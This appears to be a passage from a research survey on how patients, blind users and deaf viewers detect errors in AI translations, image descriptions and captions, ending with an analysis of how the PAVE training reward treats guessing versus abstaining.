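A translation that is correct in one variety of a language can mislead readers of another. In Mexico, "cada tercer día" (literally "every third day") is an ordinary way of saying "every other day". A Mexican rater would approve it on a medicine sheet, but a patient from Spain could reasonably wait an extra day between tablets. The name of a language can also be too vague to identify the variety. In April 2026, the organisers of WMT added a note that the Armenian in their test was Eastern Armenian.

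Some languages have formal and informal words for "you", so a translator working from English has to choose between them. An elderly patient may find a Spanish text that calls her "tú" disrespectful, but a rater who doesn't know her age has no reason to object. *What is MQM*, a guide by the translation company Smartling, includes an error type called "audience appropriateness" that could cover this, but raters can apply it only if someone tells them who the audience is.

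Reading level is even harder to judge. Professional translators are skilled readers, and when a Chinese phrase is stiff or unclear they can check the English original, which the patient cannot do. Asking her whether she understood may not be enough, since Mehandru and colleagues cite research finding that people with limited health literacy can overestimate how well they have understood their instructions. A better test is to ask her what she is going to do. Freitag and colleagues mention earlier work that evaluated translations with reading-comprehension questions, but MQM and the metrics built on it have no such step. Research on how often raters miss these needs seems scarce.

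### Errors in medical translations

The best-known early figures come from a 2019 study of Google Translate by Khoong and colleagues, which Mehandru and colleagues summarise. It found a risk of clinically significant harm in 2% of sentences from discharge instructions translated into Spanish and 8% of those translated into Chinese. Translation systems have changed a lot since then.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, published in 2025, compares AI with professional translators in four languages. Other professional translators scored 148 sections in each language without knowing whether AI or a professional had translated them. The table shows how many sections, and how many complete sets of instructions, contained at least one error that could affect the patient's care.

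| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Complete sets, AI | Complete sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, AI did about as well as the professionals, and the difference in complete sets (8 versus 4 out of 34) could be due to chance. In Somali, almost every section had a serious error. A Somali-speaking patient is also less likely than a Spanish-speaking one to find a nurse who reads her language, so a casual check is less likely to catch these errors.

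These figures don't mean that AI has got worse since 2019, because a section can contain several sentences and the two studies judged harm differently. More than half of the complete Chinese sets by professional translators also contained serious errors. Translators usually disagree a lot when they rate translations, so this may reflect both real mistakes and strict raters. But the raters applied the same standard to AI and to people, and AI did much worse in three of the four languages.

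The newest language models are probably better than this in major languages, given how well 2025 systems did in the English–Japanese test by Zouhar and colleagues. But the gap between languages remains. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the smallest version of Google's TranslateGemma on general text. It averaged 81 out of 100 on one metric for translations into Russian and 45 for Swahili. Their training raised the Swahili score to 51. Larger models would do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a model that handles Spanish safely will also handle Somali safely.

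### Helping the sender decide

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four ways to help people decide whether to share a translation they can't read. They recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of the 72 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The participant then saw one kind of aid and decided again.

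- *Error highlights* marked suspicious words in the Spanish text, using a quality-estimation model.
- *Explanations* were short assessments in English by a language model, Llama 3.
- *Back-translation* showed the Spanish text turned back into English by Google Translate.
- *Question tables* listed a few questions about the English sentence, with one column of answers from the original and another from the back-translation. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and colours showed whether the two answers matched.

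Half of the translations were safe to share. Without any aid, participants accepted 73.3% of the safe translations but held back only 50.9% of the unsafe ones, no better than chance.

| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Good translations accepted, after | Bad translations held back, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanations | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
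| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question tables | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Every aid except error highlights produced a statistically significant improvement. One participant complained that the highlights didn't explain what the marked words meant, which made them useless to someone who couldn't read Spanish. People with question tables finished with the highest accuracy, but they had also started highest. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for back-translation, and the two groups' final scores didn't differ significantly. Explanations helped people catch bad translations but also led them to change a right answer to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7–8% for back-translation and question tables.

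The study's answer key comes from five bilingual annotators who judged 40 translations and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.449 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Ki and colleagues kept the 20 translations with the most agreement. Even among these, an average of one annotator in five would have shared a translation that the study counts as bad. Harder cases would probably have lowered everyone's accuracy.

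The protection these aids offer depends on how common errors are. Suppose a nurse with a question table is as accurate as Ki's participants and checks 1,000 sections in Spanish, 7% of which contain a serious error. She hands over 22 of the 70 bad sections and holds back 141 of the 930 good ones. If 92% of the sections contain a serious error, as in Somali, she hands over 288 bad sections and 68 good ones, so four out of five of the sections she approves are unsafe. The real result for Somali could be worse, because the back-translation would also be less reliable.

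### When back-translation misleads

Back-translation can hide an error by reversing it. A system might translate "drug" in a nurse's instruction, "Stop taking the drug if you get a rash," as "droga", which in much of the Spanish-speaking world usually means an illegal drug. The patient may think the warning doesn't apply to her medicine and keep taking it. Back-translation turns "droga" back into "drug", so the nurse sees her exact original sentence. A question table doesn't reveal the error either, because the answer to "What should you stop taking?" is "the drug" in both columns.

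Back-translation can also raise a false alarm. If the nurse writes "Take one tablet every other day" for a Mexican patient, "cada tercer día" is a good translation, but it translates back literally as "every third day". The nurse sees what looks like a dosing error and holds back a correct sheet. The two answers in a question table would differ as well.

Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation in a setting closer to the nurse's. They asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give each of the 28 translations to a patient. The physicians first judged the translations unaided. Then 30 judged them again with the quality-estimation labels, and 35 with a back-translation by Google Translate.

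Overall, the labels worked better than back-translation. A score that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. Back-translation worked better for the dangerous sentences. For example, 94% of the physicians with a back-translation held back a mistranslated instruction about taking two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those with a label. For a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Physicians with labels were better at accepting good translations and had more confidence in their tool, at 2.6 out of 5 against 1.6.

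A hospital should give more weight to the dangerous sentences than to the overall score. Back-translation was the better aid by that standard, although the physicians who used it trusted it less. Physicians in the study were also told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to give the patient a doubtful translation.

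Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to write requests for online forms. Software translated the requests into Czech or Estonian, and participants could rephrase their English until they were satisfied, rather than just accept or reject a finished translation. Native speakers then rated the translations. Showing participants a back-translation raised their confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but didn't significantly improve the translations. Overall, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

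Rephrasing the English sometimes improved the translation. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech came out as teaching "my son, an Englishman". Changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. But when another participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date", the Czech for an expired identity card became an ungrammatical phrase about an obsolete one. The gains may have been so small because people partly solved the problem by changing the message. When they rewrote a sentence with only a back-translation to guide them, the Czech or Estonian was rated 0.33 points closer to their English, but their English was rated 0.24 points further from what they had been asked to say.

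The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Ki's participants had only to spot a bad translation, while Zouhar's had to repair one. Ki and colleagues also inserted errors into good human translations, so Google Translate was not especially likely to reverse them on the way back. In the other two studies, the same or closely related software translated in both directions and could hide a mistake by making it again in reverse. Ki's results may therefore make back-translation look somewhat more reliable than it is. A nurse could reduce the risk by using a different system for the return trip, although if the two systems learned from similar text, the second might still hide the "droga" error.

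All three studies tested people who could read the original. The patient can't use a back-translation into English, so she would need different help. Ki and colleagues suggest that a future study could give readers of the translation explanations in their own language, or highlights in the text. Highlights did little for English speakers, but a Spanish reader would at least understand the marked words and could ask the nurse about them, through an interpreter, before going home.

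## How blind and deaf users detect errors

Blind people have worked out many ways to check an app's answers, and Alharbi and colleagues collected a good number of them in their 26 interviews. A patient who doubts her instruction sheet can take it back to the nurse, but a blind person who doubts an app's answer about a tin in her kitchen usually has only the tin, the phone and what she already knows to check it with.

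### Checks that don't need sight

Touch and hearing are the quickest ways to check an AI description. One participant shakes tins, because beans, corn and tomatoes sound different. Another got the answer "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar" for a packet of corn on the cob, but recognised the packet by feeling the cellophane. A third was told by the app that a dress shirt was light blue, but could tell from the fabric that it was the lavender one. These checks take seconds and expose nothing private, but they only work on things within reach that feel or sound different. Smell could distinguish oregano from dill once the jar is open. Only sight can distinguish a box of 100 mg tablets from an otherwise identical box of 200 mg tablets, unless the box has braille on it.

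Checking output against prior knowledge takes even less effort. Participants corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" and "Heetos" to "Cheetos" without stopping to think. One knew that a bar they often visited didn't sell the brands Be My AI had listed. This check misses errors that are as plausible as the truth. For example, an app turned "10/01" in a work document into a deadline of October 1st, when the writer meant January 10th.

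Sometimes people can test an answer by using it. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of their office phone, rang it, and reached the school counsellor instead. This works well for a phone number, but testing a medication dose by taking it could cause serious harm.

Users can also check an answer by asking again. For *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 blind people, some of whom repeated a question later or in a new chat to see whether the answer changed. The researchers also gave participants a photo of a man with a dog, which Be My AI described as a guide dog, probably a Rottweiler. Some participants were suspicious because Rottweilers rarely work as guide dogs. One asked whether the app was sure of the breed and got a confident reply. The same participant learned more by asking for proof that it was a guide dog, because the app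 replied that it had assumed so from the white cane.

The app consistently mixed up which hand held the cane and which held the leash, so asking again would only have made the mistake look more reliable. Questioning the description doesn't always help either. When one of Alharbi's participants asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, the app did not change its answer.

Taking a new photo helps when blur, glare or bad framing caused the error, but it takes time and encourages users to blame themselves. Adnin and Das found that every participant first blamed a wrong description on a poor photo. One suggested that the upload had distorted the picture of the man with the dog, which would explain the swapped hands. Someone who thinks this way may keep photographing an object that the model can't recognise from any angle.

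A second app or device can reveal errors made by the first, but users often still can't tell which answer is right. When one participant photographed a room, one app identified a clock and another identified a hat. Another participant noticed that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with a second app because the buttons had symbols and the alternative mainly read text. Every extra app also takes time and may send the photo to another company.

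A sighted person can catch almost any visible error, but asking for help means giving up some privacy and independence. Participants in Alharbi's study asked for help casually when little was at stake. One checked the colour of a shirt with the driver who had come to pick them up. For important matters, participants went to someone they trusted. One asked their father where to point the camera at a utility bill, so that the app could read the amount due without capturing the account number.

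Privacy concerns may make a blind person reluctant to show a bank letter to either a person or an app for a second opinion. In the survey by Hanuschock and Silverman, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would rather have an AI tool than a person read sensitive documents to them, provided the tool didn't save or share the images. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users preferred it.

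Some blind users protect themselves from errors by not asking questions whose answers they can't check, such as whether a shirt has a stain. But they then get no help with some of the tasks for which they most need sight.

### How many errors people find

Interviews can show how people check, but not how often they succeed. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) measured this with 12 blind and low-vision people in their own homes. They gave each participant 15 groceries, some hard to tell apart by touch, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and an app trained to recognise exactly those products. Participants photographed each item twice, in two rounds, and each time judged whether the app's label was right and reported how certain they were.

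The app's labels were correct 76% of the time. On average, participants noticed 49% of the errors, and they rarely rejected a correct label. Each person accepted about 25.5 labels, of which 3.7 were wrong, so checking reduced the error rate from 24% among all labels to 14% among accepted ones.

Participants' certainty did little to help them detect errors. They felt certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a correct label and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Even if they had ignored every label they felt unsure about, roughly 14% of the labels they relied on would still have been wrong.

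Practice didn't help much. In the second round, participants took 4.2 seconds to decide instead of 6.8, but they found 46% of the errors instead of 51%, a drop that could be due to chance. They also felt less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same item different labels. Comparing items did help one participant, who noticed a mistake only when the app labelled two different cans of sparkling water as apricot. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

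People probably find fewer errors in daily life, because these participants knew they were looking for errors and had heard a list of all 15 products. Hong and Kacorri's interviews covered 20 cases of a participant regularly using a particular app, and in nine of them the participant never checked its output. However, some errors may be easier to find in daily life, because the researchers deliberately chose some similar products, and a tin of soup is easier to tell from a bag of crisps than one cola is from another.

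Even careful people can miss absurd errors. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatically described pictures. Four of the descriptions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that this could happen. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that America's best days were behind it. The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the software described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder were an older man. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two statues, but the software described a person with a tennis racquet. A participant suggested that the person with the racquet might be a gay tennis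 player.

The participant who imagined the older skateboarder said she trusted descriptions only about half the time and had her daughter check photos before she shared them. Yet she said she would probably have shared this one. The software of 2017 made wilder mistakes than current models do. Today's errors usually fit their context better, so people are even less likely to catch them using prior knowledge.

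### Trust and wrong answers in daily use

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues compared users' ratings of an app with the accuracy of the answers it gave them in daily life. The 20 blind and low-vision participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. The researchers judged that 549 of the follow-up questions could be answered from the photos. The app gave wholly or partly false answers to 22.2% of these and abstained on 10.8%. For questions about reading text, it gave wholly or partly false answers to 34.6% and abstained on 17.9%. Of the answers it did give about text, 46% contained something false.

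The ratings and the error rates don't cover exactly the same things. Participants rated each use of the app as a whole, including the short description that came first, and 92% of those descriptions had no invented details. About a third of the uses involved no follow-up question. Even so, participants gave low trust scores, 1 or 2 out of 5, to only about 6% of the uses they rated. Those scores typically came from people who had discovered the error by acting on the answer or asking someone. In one case, the app gave the wrong position for a car stereo button. An error that nobody discovers, such as a wrong cooking time, can still get a high rating.

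Ratings do reflect large differences in quality. In an earlier diary study by the same group, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions matched what a person would have written, and average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5. So users notice when a system is generally bad, but they may not notice which of a good system's answers are wrong. The newer study used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, and if so, people may also check them less.

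In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, Hanuschock and Silverman report that 21% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions had experienced a mistake that hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Yet 59% of disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, rated the descriptions mostly accurate, compared with 52% of nondisabled users. One respondent avoided serious mistakes on a tax form only by checking the AI's reading with a person. The 21% can include only people who eventually found out about a mistake. The higher rate may also reflect riskier uses, such as reading medicine labels, which sighted people seldom need AI to do.

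### When two apps agree

Checking with a second app is most useful when the two apps make different mistakes. Suppose each app misreads 20% of labels. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same label 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that a quarter of the photos are blurred, and that each app misreads 65% of the blurred photos and 5% of the sharp ones. Each app is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but both are wrong in

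0.25 × 0.65² + 0.75 × 0.05² = 0.1075

or about 11% of cases. The table uses these invented figures and assumes the worst case, in which two wrong answers always match.

| | Independent errors | Errors linked by blur | Blurred photos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 71% | 12% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 18% | 46% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 11% | 42% |
| Chance of error when the apps agree | 6% | 13% | 78% |

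When both apps give the same answer about a blurred photo, that answer is more likely to be wrong than right, and a blind user may not know the photo is blurred. If both apps made exactly the same mistakes, they would both be wrong 20% of the time and never disagree, so the second app would not reveal any errors. Real models do share mistakes. Three of the four models that Garg and colleagues tested identified the same Sprite Zero as Pepsi.

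A second app is therefore a better check if the user also takes a new photo, preferably from another side. Scanning the barcode or calling the pharmacist is better still, because blur in the first photo can't affect either check.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated the comparison of image descriptions in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their system has three models describe the same photo three times each. Another model then breaks the nine descriptions into single facts, groups the facts about the same thing, and merges them into one text. A user might hear that a coffee table has "a marble or glass or wood top", with the number of descriptions that support each version. A shorter summary lists what the models agree on, where they disagree, and what only one of them mentions.

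Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the system on nine difficult images, including blurred photos, charts and questions of taste. They had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. They received a single description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged text and summary for the other three.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
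|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| False alarms, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the merged text and summary, participants flagged nearly five times as many claims as with a single description, and a smaller share of their flags were false alarms. They also became more sceptical, which was reasonable because the researchers had chosen images that models struggled with. Fourteen of the 15 preferred some form of comparison to a single description. Most found the plain list of descriptions exhausting, because a screen reader reads them one after another and the listener has to remember the differences.

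The fivefold increase probably overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. The study also counted only the errors people flagged, so it doesn't give a detection rate comparable to Hong and Kacorri's 49%.

Participants relied almost entirely on disagreement between the models, which was the reason for 112 of the 118 flags they raised when using the merged text and summary. This method can't catch an error that all the models make. It can also lead users to doubt a true detail that only some models mention. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because some models had left it out. Another said she felt "pretty secure" about anything all the models agreed on. That would be risky with a blurred medicine label, since all nine descriptions come from the same photo.

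### When stated confidence helps

An app could also indicate how likely its answer is to be right. MacLeod and colleagues tested ways to word this in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users, who each read ten tweets with automatic picture descriptions. For some participants, the wording stressed the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat". For others, it stressed the chance of error, such as "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". Other versions used words instead of numbers.

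The four descriptions that fitted their tweets badly were all wrong. Participants trusted these descriptions less when the wording stressed the chance of error (1.8 out of 3, compared with 2.0) and found them less helpful for understanding the picture (3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8). The wording made no significant difference to their trust in the captioning software as a whole, which averaged 3.9 out of 5.

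Four other descriptions fitted their tweets well, and the wording didn't change how much participants trusted them. But at least two were also wrong. The software had described two floating otters as a bear swimming, and pasta with pesto as a plate of food with broccoli. Participants rated the well-fitting descriptions slightly more helpful when the wording stressed error (4.0 instead of 3.8). A warning made people more suspicious of descriptions that already looked odd, but not of plausible mistakes.

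The software's confidence was a poor guide at the upper end. The four descriptions with a stated confidence of 25% or less were all wrong, but so were two of the four above 90%. One of those described an alligator on a golf course as a horse, with 98% confidence, and one version of the wording added, "There's no way I'm wrong about this." The researchers picked only ten tweets, and picked them for their extremes, so the sample can't show how reliable the software's confidence was in general. It does show the danger of overconfidence, which can lead a user to skip a check she needs, whereas a low figure leads at worst to an unnecessary check.

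Stated confidence helps most when it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. The user can then decide whether an answer is reliable enough for her purpose. An 80% chance is enough for choosing a tin of soup, but with the payoffs from the earlier medicine example, she should act only on answers above 83%.

Calibration is hard to achieve, and users can't easily check it. One of Alharbi's participants objected that an app has only its own measurements and can't compare its reading with the original document. Others thought that a confidence percentage would at least save them time, because they would know when to look for a sighted reader. The share of models' descriptions that agree can't replace calibrated confidence, because nine out of nine models can agree and still be wrong if they are all given the same bad photo.

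An app that declines to answer gives users some of the same information, but only if it declines for the right reasons. Hong and Kacorri's app answered "Don't know" when its confidence in the best label was below 40% or when its guesses were spread too widely. Participants most often responded by turning the object to show another side, which was a useful step. But nearly a quarter of the labels the app gave were wrong, so the threshold was far too low for uses where a mistake could be dangerous. In the diary study, the model often declined to answer because it treated a text as private. It still gave confident answers when the text was unreadable, so users couldn't assume that getting an answer meant the photo was clear enough.

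Hedging in ordinary prose can mislead in a similar way. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study became suspicious of phrases such as "appears to be". One judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Even accurate hedging is of limited use if it applies to a whole page. One of Alharbi's participants wanted the app to mark the uncertain text in a document so that they would know what to check.

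### Checking captions

Many deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers can check a caption against the speaker's lips, any sound they can hear, and the context. One check can catch errors that another misses. "Mine" and "nine" sound alike, but the lips close only for "mine". "Pat", "bat" and "mat" look alike on the lips, but someone with enough hearing can tell them apart. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are hard to distinguish by sight or sound. Lip-reading also requires a visible face and captions that keep up with the speech, so it can't be used for voice-overs and is difficult for most live television with delayed captions.

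Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) viewers can use context to spot captions that make no sense, but not a missing "not" if the sentence still makes sense without it. Sometimes they can tell from the pictures or from a reply that the caption has missed something. There seems to be little research on how many caption errors they catch in these ways. Viewers also suspect errors that aren't there, as in the pilot study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues.

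In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 13 of the 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing caption users (24%) reported a mistake that had harmed them, compared with 14 of the 315 nondisabled users (4%). Caption users described a wrong date for a citizenship ceremony and a racial slur that a colleague had never spoken. One wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog." Disabled users rated captions as less accurate than nondisabled users did (50% called them mostly accurate, against 59%), which was not the case for image descriptions. But most of these disabled users could hear, so the figures don't show whether deaf viewers are more sceptical of captions than blind people are of descriptions.

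Caption software can mark words that may be wrong. Research on these marks has mostly asked people what they like. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) reports a 2017 study by Berke and colleagues in which users preferred italics, underlining, or bold yellow text for uncertain words. In its own design sessions, deaf and hard-of-hearing students preferred red squiggly lines to plain underlining because the squiggles were familiar from word processors. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues cite another study in which hard-of-hearing people were more open to such marks than deaf people, some of whom reacted badly. This may be because a hard-of-hearing viewer can listen more closely around a marked word, while a deaf viewer may learn only that the word is unreliable. There seem to be no trials of whether marks help viewers catch more errors.

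Much would depend on how well the software detects its own mistakes. Suppose a broadcaster used the best detector tested by Barański and colleagues on a programme with 100 captions that contained invented text. It would mark 59 of them and miss the other 41, and it would also mark about 50 captions that contained nothing invented. A viewer who took the absence of a mark as a sign of accuracy would trust the 41 missed captions more than she does now.

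Marking uncertain words in captions is likely to be more useful in conversation than on television, because a deaf person can check the words with the speaker. If a doctor's captioning app underlines "fifty" in "take fifty milligrams", the patient can ask the doctor to write the number down. But if the app gets the number wrong and doesn't underline it, she has no reason to ask.

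## Turning recipients' needs into a training reward

A developer can't ask recipients about every output during training, when a system may write tens of thousands of them. The developer needs a score that software can calculate and that still reflects what recipients need. Two recent papers show how to create such a score. The first develops criteria starting from the opinions of a few blind people, and the second uses those criteria to train a model.

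### From a blind person's fear to a sighted person's checklist

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) asked six blind or low-vision (BLV) people to rate directions that models had written from photos of streets and rooms. Each set of directions answered a request, such as entering a particular shop. Participants rated how afraid each set made them, whether they could act on it, and whether it was sufficient, concise and good overall.

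The directions did well on fear and actionability, but participants disliked how the models presented them. They wanted a short overview followed by details, with clear directions and distances in metres or steps. They found general warnings about cars or pedestrians mostly unhelpful, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini often added these when it polished the texts. In a second round, four people, two of them new, preferred directions that followed a fixed template. They also preferred texts that a person had corrected, without knowing which those were. They disagreed about how much detail to include.

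Kim and colleagues could not recruit enough blind and low-vision (BLV) people to provide thousands of ratings, so they used 25 sighted annotators who could see the photos. The researchers replaced some of the questions because a sighted person can't report a blind person's fear.

| What BLV participants rated | What sighted annotators checked | What the change loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Whether the actions are safe, and whether the text invents anything | Whether true directions leave the listener too anxious to set off |
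| Actionability | Whether the directions and distances are right | Whether the listener can judge ten metres or find "two o'clock" |
| Sufficiency, conciseness, overall quality | The same three questions | The view of someone who would use the directions |

The change also helps guard against false reassurance. "The path ahead is clear" lowers a blind listener's fear whether or not it is true, so a reward based on her fear could teach a model to say it when it is false. An annotator with the photo can mark the false claim down. But the marking scale is lenient. A text with one wrong direction still gets 4 out of 5, although Kim and colleagues warn that a single spatial mistake can be a critical risk to a blind walker.

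The researchers used the annotators' scores as test data and had GPT-4o mini score another 1,570 texts on similar criteria for training. They call the dataset VL-GUIDEDATA and the scorer they trained VL-GUIDE-S. The scorer is a vision-language model that first learns to predict a single human score for ordinary pairs of images and texts. It condenses each photo and text into a list of numbers, z. A linear formula, Wz + b, then turns z into a separate score for each criterion, so a developer can see whether a text failed on distance or on length.

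Kim and colleagues checked an early, smaller version of the scorer against BLV people's own ratings. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.103 with theirs (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The general-purpose model it started from had already reached 0.101. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.10 means the scorer puts about 55 pairs in 100 in the same order as the participants, compared with 50 by chance. Kim and colleagues judged this insufficient and moved to larger models, but they describe the final scorer's performance on VL-GUIDEDATA as still limited.

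### New questions and new reference answers

*PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used six of the seven criteria, all except overall quality, to train models that answer questions about first-person videos. The videos and questions come from EgoBlind, a collection that BLV people recorded in their daily lives. This extended the criteria from directions based on a photo to a much wider range of tasks, such as reading a phone screen, opening a suitcase or finding out what a stranger is doing.

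The needs also came from different people than those in the videos. None of the eight participants across Kim's two rounds named a guide dog among their main navigation aids, but some people in the videos have one. Seven of the eight were men, and seven were between 48 and 55. Even in a random group of eight blind people, there would be a 17% chance (0.8 to the power of 8) that nobody had a need shared by one blind person in five.

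Li and colleagues also revised EgoBlind's reference answers to fit the criteria. They used GPT-4o mini to score each original answer out of 100 based on frames from the video. They kept answers that scored at least 85 and used Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to revise the rest. Four reviewers then checked every question and answer against the video.

Many of the new answers are more useful. For "How do I open this suitcase?", the original answer was "Just open it," and the new one is to find the zip along the side and pull it all the way round. Other new answers contradict the originals. When someone asked whether it was clear to cross the street, the original answer was "Yes," but the new one is no, because a three-wheeled vehicle is moving on the right. If the new answer is correct, training on the old one would have taught a model to tell someone to walk into traffic.

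PAVE infers the user's need from the first word of the question. "How" and "Where" lead to instructions that emphasise location and steps, and "What" leads to instructions that emphasise identification. Any other first word leads to instructions for yes-or-no questions and choices. "Where is the nearest entrance?" and "Could you help me find the way to the nearest entrance?" therefore lead to different instructions, although the person asking probably wants the same thing.

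### How the reward treats a guess

During reward training, the model writes eight answers to each question. GPT-4o mini compares them with the reference answers and gives each a correctness mark C, which is 0 or 1, and a quality score S from 0 to 5. The reward is

R = 2C + S/5

A wrong answer scores at most 1, however well it reads, and a right one scores at least 2. This prevents one of the failures described earlier, where a clear description with the wrong dose scores higher than a clumsy one with the right dose.

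The reward works less well for abstention. Sometimes the reference is itself an abstention, such as an explanation that the camera points at the ceiling and the floor isn't visible. A model that gives the same explanation is correct and gets at least 2. But if the reference does answer the question, "I can't tell" doesn't match it, so C is 0 and the reward is at most 1. Abstaining can still be right in this case, because the reviewers checked the answers against the video, while one of the models receives only eight frames, which may not show what the reference depends on.

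Suppose a right answer has a quality score of 4, a wrong one 1 and an abstention 3. (These scores are invented.) The rewards are then 2.8, 0.2 and 0.6. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing pays when

p × 2.8 + (1 − p) × 0.2 > 0.6

which is true for any p above about 15%. No set of quality scores can raise this threshold above 50%. With the payoffs in the earlier medicine example, the system should answer only if it is more than 83% sure.

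A different rule lets the developer choose the threshold, t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Guessing pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. The medicine example, with a cost of 5, is the same rule with t at five-sixths.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering, PAVE | Average reward for answering, t = 0.9 |
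|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 1.76 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 2.67 | 0.5 |
| Abstaining instead | 0.60 | 0 |

Replacing PAVE's reward with this rule would not be enough, because the training method rescales the rewards. For each question, it subtracts the average reward of the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose seven answers abstain and one guesses. The guess's rescaled reward is 2.65 if it is right and -2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 9 points or 0.9. In such groups, training therefore favors guessing whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever t the developer chose. Subtracting the average without dividing would restore the chosen threshold.

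PAVE also discards every group that contains no correct answer. When the reference gives an answer, a group of seven abstentions and one guess is therefore used for training only if the guess is right, which teaches the model to guess. In groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the wrong answers usually score lowest, which somewhat discourages bad guesses, but the abstentions generally score below the average too.

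Li and colleagues don't report how often their models abstain, but they did test one model, before its reward training, without showing it any video. It still got 27% of the questions right, with an average quality score of 1.65. That comes to an average reward of 0.87, more than the 0.8 for a well-phrased abstention with a quality score of 4. With t at 0.9, the same answers would average −6.3 if every miss was a guess.

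An abstention can also be worth more than 0 to the user. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025) extracted instructions from Be My AI that require the app to suggest calling a volunteer when it isn't sure of its answer. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −9 and reaching a volunteer 0.5, the app should answer only when it is more than 95% sure.

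### Ten more right answers

Li and colleagues tested their models on 1,091 questions. The table shows the results for the best of the three, InternVL2.5-8B.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on these videos | 54.4% | 2.91 |
| Trained on EgoBlind's original answers | 55.6% | 2.92 |
| Trained on the rewritten answers | 62.9% | 3.07 |
| With instructions chosen by the question's first word | 66.1% | 3.19 |
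| With reward training (PAVE) | 67.0% | 3.29 |

The paper's main comparison shows a rise from 62.9% to 67.0%, or 45 more correct answers. Reward training accounts for only ten of them. It added eight correct answers for the second model and four for the third, whose quality score fell very slightly. The rewritten answers made the biggest difference, but the test also used rewritten answers as references. Some of that gain may therefore come from learning what the rewritten answers usually say, rather than from recognizing more accurately what the videos show.

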